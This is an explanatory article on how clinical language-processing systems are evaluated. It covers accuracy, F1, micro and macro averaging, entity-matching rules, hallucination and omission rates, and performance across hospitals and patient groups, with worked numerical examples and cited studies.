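# Evaluation metrics for clinical language processing and what they show about clinical reliability

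## Clinical text tasks, reference answers and the meaning of reliability

Clinical natural language processing uses software to read or write the text of medical care, such as admission notes, radiology reports, discharge summaries and messages between patients and doctors. Much of the information about a patient exists only as text. Psychiatry is an extreme case, because few laboratory tests can show how severe a mental symptom is. Clinicians also abbreviate, misspell and paste text. *The 2019 n2c2/OHNLP Track on Clinical Semantic Textual Similarity* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2020) cites an analysis of 23,630 progress notes whose writers had typed only 18% of the text by hand and had copied or imported the rest.

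Developers compare systems using evaluation metrics, which score how closely a system's outputs match a set of reference answers. A reference answer is made by people and may be a label, a marked phrase, a grammatical analysis or a whole note. Clinical reliability is how dependably a system, in the setting where people use it, avoids errors that could change a patient's care. How well a metric indicates clinical reliability varies from task to task.

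### The tasks

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) offers a convenient overview of the field. It is a benchmark, meaning a fixed collection of tasks with reference answers and scoring rules. It draws 87 tasks from 59 collections of clinical text in nine languages and tests 95 large language models on them. A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text in reply to instructions. Of the tasks, 68 come from health records and published case reports, and the other 19 come from online consultations between patients and doctors.

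In classification, the system reads a text and picks a label from a fixed list. For example, it should label a dictated letter about a knee replacement "orthopaedics". Coding is classification with a very long list, such as the ICD-10 catalogue of diagnoses, in which the correct code for "type 2 diabetes, no complications" is E11.9.

Extraction means finding phrases and classifying them. For example, the line "Started metoprolol for atrial fibrillation; denies chest pain; mother had breast cancer" names one treatment and three medical problems, but the patient has only one of the problems. One BRIDGE task therefore also requires labelling each problem as present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, or belonging to someone else. A companion task involves identifying relations between phrases, such as whether a treatment improved a problem, caused it, or was simply given for it.

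A parser works out a sentence's grammar by attaching each word to the word it depends on, called its head, and labelling the relation between them. In "No fever or productive cough", it should attach "no" to "fever" and join "cough" to "fever", so that a later program can infer that the patient has neither. If the parser attaches "cough" somewhere else, that program may record a cough the patient does not have. BRIDGE contains no parsing task because parsing is a step inside other software that clinicians seldom see.

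Other tasks require a number. In the shared task that Wang and colleagues organised, systems rated how close two clinical sentences are in meaning, from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent). The practical aim was to find and remove redundant text. *Using Character-Level and Entity-Level Representations* gives an example of a pair rated 1, in which one sentence reports no swelling in the legs and the other a normal pulse at the wrists. Severity scoring rates a patient's symptoms. In *Automatic mining of symptom severity from psychiatric evaluation notes*, Karystianis, Nevado and colleagues (2017) built programs that read a first psychiatric evaluation and return 0 for no symptoms, 1 for mild, 2 for moderate and 3 for symptoms that require hospital or emergency care. A more recent system, described in *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation*, predicts a separate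 score for each of nine items on a depression scale.

The last tasks are summarisation and note writing, where the output is free text. In one BRIDGE task, the model reads an online conversation between a parent and a paediatrician and writes a report with six headings, from chief complaint to advice. If the parent says the child has coughed for three days and has no temperature, the report might begin "Cough for three days, no fever".

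Each task has its customary metric.

| Task | Customary metric | What the metric expresses | Primary metric in BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification; one code per document | Accuracy, F1 | How often the label is right; F1 balances false alarms against misses | Accuracy |
| Judging whether one statement follows from another | Accuracy | How often the label is right | Accuracy |
| Extraction of entities and relations; codes for single phrases | Precision, recall, F1 | How many reported items are correct, and how many of the correct items the system reported | F1 over each item with all its attributes |
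| Parsing | UAS and LAS | Share of words attached to the right head, without and with the right link name | No such task |
| Sentence similarity | Pearson correlation | How closely the system's ratings rise and fall with the human ratings | Accuracy |
| Severity scoring | Mean absolute error | Average distance from the human rating | No separate task type |
| Question answering, summarisation, note writing | ROUGE, BERTScore | Shared words and word sequences; similarity of words according to a language model | Average of three ROUGE scores |

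Researchers have some choice of metric, even for the same task. For sentence similarity, Wang and colleagues used correlation, while BRIDGE uses accuracy, which treats answers of 4 and 0 as equally wrong when the reference is 5. For summaries, Wu and colleagues computed ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEU-4, which, like ROUGE, measures shared word sequences. They found that all the metrics showed broadly the same trend, and made ROUGE the primary one because it separated the models more clearly. That is a sensible reason to choose a metric for ranking models, but it doesn't show whether a clinician would rank them the same way.

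### From texts to a score

Suppose a hospital wants to know how well a system finds drug allergies in discharge summaries. A team draws 500 summaries from the archive, asks two nurses to mark every allergy, runs the system on the same summaries, compares its list with the nurses', and averages the results into one score. Nearly every score in the field is produced this way, and each step can lose information that matters to patients.

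The texts used in an evaluation may not resemble those the system will process in practice. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, cites a review in the journal *JAMA* which found that only 5% of evaluations of medical language models used real patient data. Real data can be unrepresentative too. To protect privacy, Wang and colleagues kept only sentences that appeared in several patients' records, because such sentences seldom identify anyone. They then kept only pairs with similar wording. The privacy filter works, but it favours boilerplate and tends to exclude sentences that describe what is unusual about one patient. Some of the remaining pairs compare two versions of "Thank you for choosing" a care team. Even within the Mayo Clinic, the source of all the sentences, the median system reached a correlation of 0.84 on sentences from the newer record software and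 0.78 on sentences from the older.

Reference answers also depend on the people who write them. In the psychiatric data that Karystianis and colleagues used, two expert psychiatrists rated each of 541 evaluations and differed on about 40% of them. A third annotator settled the disagreements. Developers worked from a single rating per patient, so a program that gave the same rating as the overruled psychiatrist was marked wrong. Wang and colleagues instead used the average of two annotators' ratings as the reference. Their annotators reached a weighted kappa of 0.6, which they call moderate (kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect). Averaging can produce a reference that neither annotator chose, such as 3 when one gives a pair 2 and the other gives it 4.

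Some of the resulting reference scores are hard to defend. An instruction to take minocycline, an antibiotic, and one to take oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, received a similarity score of 3.0, while oxycodone and pantoprazole, which reduces stomach acid, received 1.0. One annotator explained that painkillers and antibiotics appear together more often in the records. Two of the annotators were nurses, and both agreed that pharmacists should help with such pairs in future. A system that rated the drugs by their pharmacology would probably score lower against these references.

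Annotators can disagree for reasons other than carelessness. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement between annotators, warns that low agreement may reflect an ambiguous task or vague guidelines, and recommends publishing the spread of labels along with the agreement figure. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) gives the example of classifying bone marrow cells, on which trained pathologists differ, so 94% accuracy against the reference labels does not mean that the system matches clinical reality 94% of the time. Both works favour "soft labels", which record how opinion divided instead of forcing a single answer. Soft labels seem right for severity ratings, where the line between mild and moderate is a matter of judgement. They help less when an annotator has simply overlooked an allergy, and such mistakes occur even in published reference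 notes. Wu and colleagues took all of BRIDGE's references from the original collections without having clinicians label them again, and list this among the study's limitations. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, note that some new models have enough knowledge to correct poor reference answers, and count this as both a benefit and a problem.

The instructions alone can change a system's score substantially. When Wu and colleagues added five worked examples to each BRIDGE task, the overall score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5 out of 100. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) report that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of 82 of the 95 models. Answer format can also affect scores. In early trials, Warner and colleagues saw models lose marks for correct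 answers in the wrong layout. BRIDGE replaces an unreadable answer to a classification task with a random label, so a model that produced nothing usable on yes-or-no questions would still be right about half the time. In extraction and summarisation tasks, BRIDGE treats an unreadable answer as blank.

Averaging is the last step, and it removes the most information. If the 500 discharge summaries mention 1,000 allergies and the system finds 980, its recall is 98% whether the 20 it missed are mild rashes or life-threatening reactions to penicillin. Recall is also 98% if all 20 come from one ward with an unusual template, where the system is close to useless.

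BRIDGE averages scores within each task, then across all 87 tasks, with each task counting equally. Without worked examples, the best model for each type of task scored 87.6 at judging whether one statement follows from another, 34.7 at summarising and 9.9 at coding. These scores measure different quantities. The 34.7, for example, measures overlap of wording, not the percentage of summaries that were right. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that mixing metrics may make the overall score inconsistent, and publish separate results for each task type.

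The mixture also affects the benchmark's best-known finding. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 92 on questions from the US medical licensing exam but 44.2 on BRIDGE. *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, the announcement of the work by the hospital group Mass General Brigham, presents a similar contrast and gives the top BRIDGE score as a percentage, 44.8%. Some of the gap comes from the scoring method, because an exam score is the share of correct answers, while a BRIDGE score includes word overlap, which penalizes a good summary for wording that differs from the reference. Some of the gap is surely real, since paraphrasing cannot explain coding scores near 10. The models in the study date from 2025 and earlier, and the public leaderboard has since grown to 107 models.

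### Match, truth and consequence

It is easy to confuse whether an output matches the reference answer, whether it agrees with the patient's record, and whether its errors would change care.

A hypothetical patient tells her doctor that she stopped taking lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, two weeks ago because it made her cough. The reference note reads "Stopped lisinopril two weeks ago because of cough." One system writes "Started lisinopril two weeks ago because of cough." This matches seven of the reference's eight words but reverses the meaning, so a doctor who relies on it will think the patient is taking a drug she has stopped. Another system writes "Patient discontinued her ACE inhibitor a fortnight ago owing to cough", which shares only "ago" and "cough" with the reference but is true, because lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor. A third copies the reference and adds a blood pressure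 that the doctor measured but the reference's writer left out, so the addition is correct even though it doesn't match the reference.

A hallucination is a statement in the output that the source record or conversation does not support. An omission is a relevant fact in the source that the output leaves out. Definitions vary, so published rates are comparable only between studies that define the errors the same way. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions, defines both errors against the reference text, so the correct blood pressure above could count as a hallucination. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review, lists clinically consequential omission as a type of hallucination.

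Checking generated text against a patient's record takes more labour than checking whether it matches a reference answer, because someone has to read the record. In *VeriFact* (2025), clinicians labelled individual claims from generated text as Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed by the patient's health record. Not Supported covered both claims that the record partly supports and claims that it contradicts, so the labels do not show how serious an error is. This kind of check also cannot detect omissions, because it examines only the claims that the text makes.

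That gap is serious. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from 10 physicians on AI summaries of patients' charts. The comments were mostly favourable, but where the physicians found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. The study is small, and the true share of omissions could be higher because readers notice a missing fact only if they already know it or look for it. In one hallucination, the summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" where the chart had "moderate". That one-word error would make up only half a percent of a 200-word summary, but it could lead a physician towards the wrong treatment.

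Finding out whether errors would change care requires grading them by consequence. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) did this for generated clinical notes in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. They judged 44% of the hallucinations capable of affecting diagnosis or management. Of roughly 190 hallucinated sentences, then, about 84 could affect care, which the overall hallucination rate does not show.

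*First, do NOHARM* (2025) scores harm directly. Its 1,100 tasks are consultations in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist for advice, and experts rated the possible management options for harm. Following a system's recommendations exactly, with no doctor stepping in, carried a potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits. It found both hallucinations and omissions but judged the average error to have low potential for harm. These results are compatible because a doctor can still find a detail missing from a summary in the full record, but may have only the advice to go on when it leaves out an urgent test.

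The same software can be acceptable for one task and unacceptable for another. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool in Taiwanese hospitals that sometimes produced an average body temperature nobody had recorded. The developers tightened the instructions and required a nurse to confirm every note, but they judged the remaining risk clinically unacceptable for vital signs. They stopped using the model for those and displayed the recorded values directly. They kept using it to extract abnormal findings from radiology and examination reports, where it appeared more reliable.

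## Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 for classifying clinical text

Suppose a hospital wants to find adverse drug events, cases where a medicine harmed a patient. A classifier labels each of 1,000 notes "yes" or "no", and 10 of the notes record such an event. A pharmacist then reads every note labeled "yes".

Each answer falls into one of the four cells of a confusion matrix. A true positive (TP) is a note with an event that the classifier flags, and a false negative (FN) is a note with an event that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a note without an event that it flags anyway, and a true negative (TN) is a note without an event that it leaves alone. The usual scores all come from these four counts:

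- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all answers that are right.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged notes that really record an event.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of events that the classifier finds. Medical papers usually call it sensitivity.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of event-free notes that the classifier leaves alone.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

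| | Always answers "no" | High-recall system | High-precision system |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| False positives | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| False negatives | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| True negatives | 990 | 978 | 989 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Precision | undefined | 40% | 80% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% | 40% |
| Specificity | 100% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

A program that always outputs "no" is 99.0% accurate but finds none of the ten events. The high-recall system finds eight of them, but its accuracy is lower because it also raises 12 false alarms.

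F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a system must do well on both to get a high F1. If 10 of 1,000 notes are relevant, a system that flags every note has 100% recall and 1% precision. The ordinary average of those is about 50%, but F1 is about 2%.

In terms of the counts, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so a miss and a false alarm lower it equally, and true negatives don't affect it. This is why the two systems in the table both score 0.53, although a hospital would hardly consider them equivalent. The high-recall system gives the pharmacist 12 false alarms to read, while the high-precision system gives only one but misses six harmed patients. For a safety review, the high-recall system is clearly better. Precision would matter more if the software wrote drug reactions straight into patients' records with nobody checking, since a false entry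 could deny someone a useful drug.

Experts disagree about how useful F1 is in medicine. Olczak, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Presenting artificial intelligence, deep learning, and machine learning studies to clinicians*, consider it well suited to conditions that are rare in the data. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, assessed 32 measures on whether correct probabilities give the best expected score, and whether the measure is either purely statistical or properly accounts for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure to fail on both. They also note that the F1 score depends on which label counts as positive. If the task were to find notes without an event, the high-recall system's F1 would be 0.99 instead of 0.53, with no change in its answers.

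Accuracy and F1 can get worse when a model's probability estimates are corrected. This happened with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX does not classify text, but the same problem applies to models that do. A common rule is to recommend more extensive surgery when the estimate is 10% or above. In a study of 894 women, the estimates were too low. Correcting them raised recall, so the model caught more of the cancers, but accuracy and F1 fell because false positives also increased. The 10% rule accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer found, and F1 does not take that trade-off into account.

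### Thresholds, F-beta and fixed recall

Most classifiers produce a probability for each note, and a threshold turns it into "yes" or "no". Lowering the threshold finds more events but also raises more false alarms. A high-recall system and a high-precision system could be the same software at two thresholds, so a single F1 score may reflect the developers' choice of threshold as much as the quality of the software.

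F-beta lets the evaluator weight the two kinds of error differently:

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

With β = 2, F-beta counts each miss as much as four false alarms, so the high-recall system scores 0.67 and the high-precision system 0.44. With β = 0.5, the scores are reversed. F-beta is an improvement where everyone agrees that misses are worse, but the weight is usually a convention, and the formula still leaves out true negatives. Van Calster and colleagues reject both F-beta and F1.

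Another remedy is to fix recall at a level the hospital would accept, such as 90%, and report the precision at that level. This suits screening because precision shows how many notes the pharmacist must read for each event found. At 40% precision, the pharmacist reads five notes for every two events. This method needs many positive cases to estimate recall reliably. If a system finds eight events out of ten, its recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%.

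Van Calster and colleagues also object to fixing recall. They argue that a demand for 90% recall, though it sounds reasonable, can imply very different thresholds, and so very different numbers of false alarms per case found, depending on specificity and how common the condition is. They would start from the number of false alarms that clinicians will tolerate, which means weighting errors by harm. That is better in principle, but until people agree on the weights, reporting precision at two or three levels of recall at least lets readers see the trade-off between the two.

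### How common the condition is

Precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of notes that are truly positive. Writing p for prevalence:

Precision = recall × p / (recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The table applies this to 10,000 notes and a classifier with 90% recall and 95% specificity.

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
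| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 0.92 | 92.5% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 0.77 | 94.5% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 0.26 | 95.0% |

The classifier recognises events equally well in every row. At 1% prevalence, however, more than five of every six alarms are false, because nearly all notes are event-free and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of them. As prevalence falls, precision drops sharply while accuracy rises slightly.

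A developer who tests on equal numbers of positive and negative notes can therefore correctly report 95% precision for software that will frustrate its users with many false positives in practice. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty*, a review of AI for eye disease, recommends reporting predictive values, which include precision, at the prevalence expected where the tool will run. This is good advice for text too, and it is easy to follow because the formula requires only recall, specificity and an estimate of prevalence. It assumes that recall and specificity will stay the same in the new setting, which they may not.

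### Micro and macro averages

Diagnosis coding adds a further complication, because a system makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each of thousands of codes. Micro-averaging adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives for all codes and computes one F1 from the totals. Macro-averaging computes an F1 for each code and takes the plain average. (Where every note gets exactly one label, micro F1 is the same number as accuracy.)

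Suppose that among 1,000 discharge summaries, 500 mention hypertension and five mention Addison's disease, a dangerous shortage of adrenal hormones. A system finds 450 of the hypertension cases and raises 50 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.90. It never assigns the code for Addison's disease, so its F1 for that disease is 0. Micro F1 is 0.90 after rounding, while macro F1 is 0.45.

Real coding systems also score much higher on micro F1 than on macro F1. Liu and Nguyen (2026), in *Bridging the Version Gap*, trained a model on hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a public US database. The records contain about 26,000 different ICD-10 codes, of which some 18,000 (70%) appear fewer than ten times. The model's micro F1 was 0.571 overall but 0.107 on the rare codes alone, and its macro F1 was 0.112. An older system, PLM-ICD, had almost the same overall micro F1, 0.570, but a macro F1 of only 0.049, though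 the comparison is approximate because the data preparation differed. Judged by micro F1 alone, the two systems would seem equally good. The best model in *Beyond ICD Codes* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a similar gap on MIMIC-IV, with a micro F1 of 0.595 and a macro F1 of 0.122.

Micro and macro F1 can rank systems differently. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) compared PLM-ICD with a set of language-model agents that look codes up in the official index, as human coders do. PLM-ICD scored higher than the agents on micro F1 (0.48 to 0.43) but lower on macro F1 (0.25 to 0.28). It had been trained on records from the same intensive care unit as the test notes, which helped it with the codes common there.

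Olczak and colleagues argue that macro F1, a plain average across classes, gives small classes too much influence, and they prefer to weight each class by its frequency. The F1 for a code with two cases in the test set can indeed swing from 0 to 1 on very little evidence. But frequency weighting can let good results on common classes mask poor results on rare ones. In *Transformers and large language models are efficient feature extractors*, which classified the reasons doctors typed for prescriptions, one model had a weighted F1 of 0.93 but an F1 of 0.23 on its worst category. The safest course is to publish the score and number of cases for each class, and to look separately at any class where a miss would be dangerous.

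None of these averages shows how many patients' records are coded entirely correctly. In *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows*, Gan, Rybinski and colleagues (2024) note that a human coder has to revisit a case if even one code is wrong. None of six advanced coding models produced the exact set of codes for more than 1.1% of admissions. Human coders did so for 54% of cases in a British study of 50 cases. Gan and colleagues also criticise testing on only the 50 most common codes. In MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the database, those account for 34% of all code assignments, and every admission has at least one code outside them. They also object to using one threshold for every code, because the consequences of an error differ between codes.

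### When the software moves to another hospital

Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, tested software that detects self-harm in emergency department triage notes, the brief notes nurses write when patients arrive. They trained it on 319,288 notes written at the Royal Melbourne Hospital between 2012 and 2017, and tested it on 79,823 others from the same period. They then ran it, without changing the threshold, on 329,655 notes from the hospital's next four years and on 316,877 from a regional hospital about 150 km from Melbourne. Annotators had labelled all the notes for self-harm using the same definitions.

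| | Test set | Same hospital, 2018–2021 | Regional hospital, 2012–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Specificity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ROC AUC | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Precision-recall AUC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive note gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It stayed at 0.99, so a report giving only ROC AUC and specificity would have shown no decline. Fewer than 2% of the notes recorded self-harm, so almost any negative note is easy to rank below a positive one. The published figures imply that false alarms rose from about 0.3% to 0.5% of the notes without self-harm. Specificity rounds to 1.0 at both rates, but with so few positive notes, the increase lowers precision noticeably.

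Self-harm was slightly more common at the regional hospital (1.7% of notes against 1.4%), which should have raised precision, so prevalence cannot explain the drop. Rozova and colleagues found that the notes there described different events. Patients more often took overdoses, and words about medication carried different weight. The software also missed a case recorded with the misspelling "polupharmacy", and wrongly flagged a patient with a history of self-harm and "no new lacerations".

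The averages don't show changes over time. At the regional hospital, precision fell from early 2017 and recovered in 2019, while recall declined from the second half of 2020. Local retraining worked only with all six years of the hospital's notes from 2012 to 2017, which would take an estimated 6,320 hours to label.

How much the decline matters depends on the use. The developers consider near-perfect performance essential for flagging individual patients, and a recall of 0.73 is far too low for that. For counting cases across a population, false positives and misses can cancel out. The ratio of reported to true cases equals recall divided by precision, here 0.73 / 0.71, so the software would overcount self-harm by about 3% over the decade. The diagnosis codes in emergency records would give a far less accurate count, since in Australia and Canada they capture fewer than 40% of cases. The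 software's count for a particular quarter could still be far from the true number.

Losses can be much larger than this. *Training a Deep Contextualized Language Model for International Classification of Diseases* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022), an older Taiwanese study, reports that a coding model had a micro F1 of 0.74 at the hospital where it was trained, but 0.51 and 0.16 at two others. The hospital with the lowest score used a very different mix of codes. The best model in the prescription study, however, kept its score, with a weighted F1 of 0.97 at the Oxford hospitals that supplied the training data and 0.98 at another in Banbury. A good score at the hospital that supplied the training data doesn't show whether a model will do as well elsewhere, so a hospital has to label a sample of its own notes and check.

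### Differences between patient groups

A classifier can also work better for some patients than for others within one hospital. *Graph augmented transformers improve chemotherapy toxicity symptom extraction from clinical notes* (2026) reports an overall F1 of 0.68, computed for each patient and then averaged. F1 was 0.73 for women and 0.61 for men, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). It was 0.82 for Hispanic patients and 0.64 for non-Hispanic patients (p = 0.02).

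The ethnic difference in F1 is worth following up, but the evidence for it is weak. The study compared patients in nine different ways, so a p-value of 0.02 is not very surprising. F1 also rose with the number of diagnosis categories a patient had, from 0.54 for one category to 0.79 for more than two. An ethnic group whose patients tend to have more categories could therefore score higher even if ethnicity itself had no effect on the model's performance. Black patients had an F1 of 1.00, which almost certainly means there were very few of them.

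Comparing a model's performance across patient groups is often difficult because some groups are small. *Enhancing substance use detection in clinical notes with large language models* compared racial groups only where at least five patients in the group used the substance. With five such patients, missing one lowers recall by 20 percentage points. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* (2026) found that a large model had a precision of 0.95 for both men and women, while a much smaller model had an F1 of 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients. The paper calls this analysis exploratory because several groups were so small.

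Precision depends on prevalence, as the prevalence table shows, so if a condition is more common in one group, precision will differ between groups even when recall and specificity are identical. Recall is often more useful for comparing groups because it shows whose problems the software misses. *Performance of 4 Methods to Assess Health-Related Social Needs* compares false-negative rates (1 minus recall) across racial and ethnic groups because a patient whom the screening misses loses the chance of a referral.

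Setting a threshold to achieve a given recall across the whole population does not equalise recall between groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models, each with one threshold set to give 80% recall on validation data. In 60 of them, the racial group with the fewest false alarms also had the lowest recall, compared with about 29 expected by chance. Those models used images, but a text classifier with a single threshold could fail in the same way, and a low false-alarm rate for one group could easily be mistaken for good performance.

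### When accuracy or F1 is enough

Accuracy is adequate when the labels are about equally common and the errors about equally serious. Sorting dictated letters by specialty may qualify, since sending a letter to the wrong queue causes similar inconvenience for any specialty. Readers should still compare the accuracy score with the share of the most common label, which is the score a program would get by always choosing that label. The accuracy scores Wu and colleagues report for BRIDGE are hard to interpret without this baseline.

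F1 is adequate for comparing versions of a system on the same test set during development, when positives are rare and a miss is about as harmful as a false alarm. It also suits extraction, where the phrases a system correctly ignored can't be sensibly counted, though the evaluator must first decide which extracted phrases count as correct. For deciding whether to use a classifier on patients, the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives from local notes are more useful than a single summary score such as F1.

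## Deciding when an extracted entity or relation is correct

A system that extracts phrases from clinical notes seldom reproduces every reference phrase word for word, so the evaluator must choose a matching rule before computing F1. The rule sets how closely an extracted phrase must match the reference phrase to count as correct. Changing only this rule can move a system's F1 by more than 20 points on the same notes.

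Suppose a note reads "Takes warfarin 5 mg daily. Penicillin allergy. Denies chest pain." The reference has five items: warfarin, 5 mg, daily, penicillin allergy, and chest pain marked as denied. System A gets the first four right and correctly marks the fifth as denied, but returns only "chest" instead of "chest pain". System B returns all five phrases in full but marks chest pain as present.

| Matching rule | What must agree | F1 of system A | F1 of system B |
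|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Type and exact boundaries | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Lenient | Type and at least part of the phrase | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Token-level | Each word, scored separately | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Concept-level | Entry in a medical terminology | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Strict with negation | Type, exact boundaries, present or denied | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lenient with negation | Type, part of the phrase, present or denied | 1.00 | 0.80 |

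System B makes the more dangerous mistake because it records a symptom that the patient said she did not have. Only scoring rules that include negation count this as an error.

### Boundaries, words and concepts

Under strict matching, "chest" matches nothing in the reference, so it counts as a false positive, and the unmatched "chest pain" counts as a false negative. If system A had skipped "chest pain", it would have had only the false negative and scored 0.89 instead of 0.80. Strict F1 thus penalises a clipped phrase more than an omission. That makes little sense if a person will check the output, because a clipped phrase shows them where to look.

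Many boundary errors are harmless. *Clinical entity-aware domain adaptation in low resource setting for inflammatory bowel disease* gives the example of a system that returns "of warfarin" where the reference has "warfarin". Human annotators also disagree about boundaries. In *Automatically Recognizing Medication and Adverse Event Information*, a study of drug-safety reports, annotators' agreement on durations had a kappa of only 0.34 when the phrases they marked had to be identical. When the phrases only had to share one word, kappa was 0.95 for drug names and 0.93 for the reasons for treatment.

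Lenient matching accepts these differences, but it can also accept serious errors. It could accept "chest" as a symptom, though the word names only a part of the body. If a note said "0.5 mg" and a system returned "5 mg", a rule based on shared characters would accept a dose ten times too high. A system could also overlap with every phrase in a sentence by marking the whole sentence. *A Unified View of Evaluation Metrics for Structured Prediction* (Chen, Gantt and colleagues, 2023) formally defines one-to-one matching, which limits this problem by letting each extracted phrase match at most one reference phrase. For clinical use, it seems best to require exact values for doses and to accept overlap for symptoms.

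Token-level scoring gives partial credit. System A returns seven of the eight words in the reference phrases and no others, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 87.5%. The drawback is that longer phrases count for more, so a ten-word description of a symptom has ten times the weight of "warfarin".

Concept-level scoring compares entries in a terminology, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same. This is closer to what most hospital software needs, but it adds a lookup step that can fail. Some evaluations require both the exact phrase and the right entry. *CellExLink*, a tool for finding cell types in biomedical text, had F1 scores between 0.55 and 0.73 on three test collections under that rule. Much of the loss came from missed mentions and wrong boundaries.

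How much the matching rule matters depends on what the system extracts. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*, Katz, Dhankar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find drugs and symptoms in primary care notes from Manitoba. Its F1 was 0.50 with strict matching and 0.73 with lenient matching. For drugs alone the scores were 0.73 and 0.88, and for symptoms 0.36 and 0.64. Drug names are short and have clear boundaries, while a symptom description can reasonably end in several places. By contrast, a language model used to find identifying details in patients' records in *LLM-IE* (Hsu and Roberts, 2025) scored 0.70 under both rules.

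Published F1 scores for extraction are hard to compare unless the papers state their matching rule. The review *Adverse drug event detection using natural language processing* found that papers differed in whether they used strict or lenient matching and in how they averaged F1, and that some reported neither choice.

### Errors in extracting patient histories

Counting each kind of error separately is more informative than choosing one rule. Nghiem, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Patient History from Clinical Text*, did this for seven language models trained on clinical or biomedical text and for GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in 2024. Annotators had marked 1,449 phrases in 61 outpatient notes and sorted them into 12 types, such as chief complaint, duration of symptoms and family history. Each result fell into one of five categories:

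- Exact: the phrase and its type both match the reference.
- Relaxed: the type matches and the phrase overlaps with the reference.
- Mismatched: the phrase overlaps with the reference but has the wrong type.
- Missed: the system reports nothing that overlaps with the reference phrase.
- Extra: the system reports a phrase that the annotators did not mark.

The table gives each count as a percentage of the 1,449 reference phrases. The error rate is the sum of the mismatched, missed and extra phrases. CLAMP is a separate tool that marked basic items, such as drugs and body parts, in advance as clues for the model.

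| Model | Exact | Relaxed | Mismatched | Missed | Extra | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron with CLAMP | 49.7% | 16.0% | 8.9% | 28.2% | 24.2% | 61.4% |
| GatorTronS with CLAMP | 48.2% | 14.1% | 7.9% | 31.7% | 22.3% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4o | 25.1% | 15.3% | 13.2% | 47.6% | 103.4% | 164.1% |

The counts for GatorTron with CLAMP imply an F1 of about 0.50 with strict matching and 0.66 with lenient matching. The model missed more than a quarter of the phrases and put about 9% under the wrong type, but neither F1 score shows this. A wrong type can matter a great deal, for example if a past illness is labeled as a current complaint.

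GPT-4o's error rate exceeds 100% because it reported more extra phrases than the reference contained in total. The comparison put it at a disadvantage, since the other models had trained on annotated notes from the same collection and could learn the annotators' habits, while GPT-4o received only instructions. Some of its extra phrases may have been true statements that the annotators chose not to mark. The result is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

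Longer phrases were harder to match exactly. With GatorTron and CLAMP, exact matches averaged 1.8 words, missed phrases 3.3 and relaxed matches 4.7. The error rate was 94% for symptoms that accompany the main complaint and 18% for family history, which had only 45 phrases.

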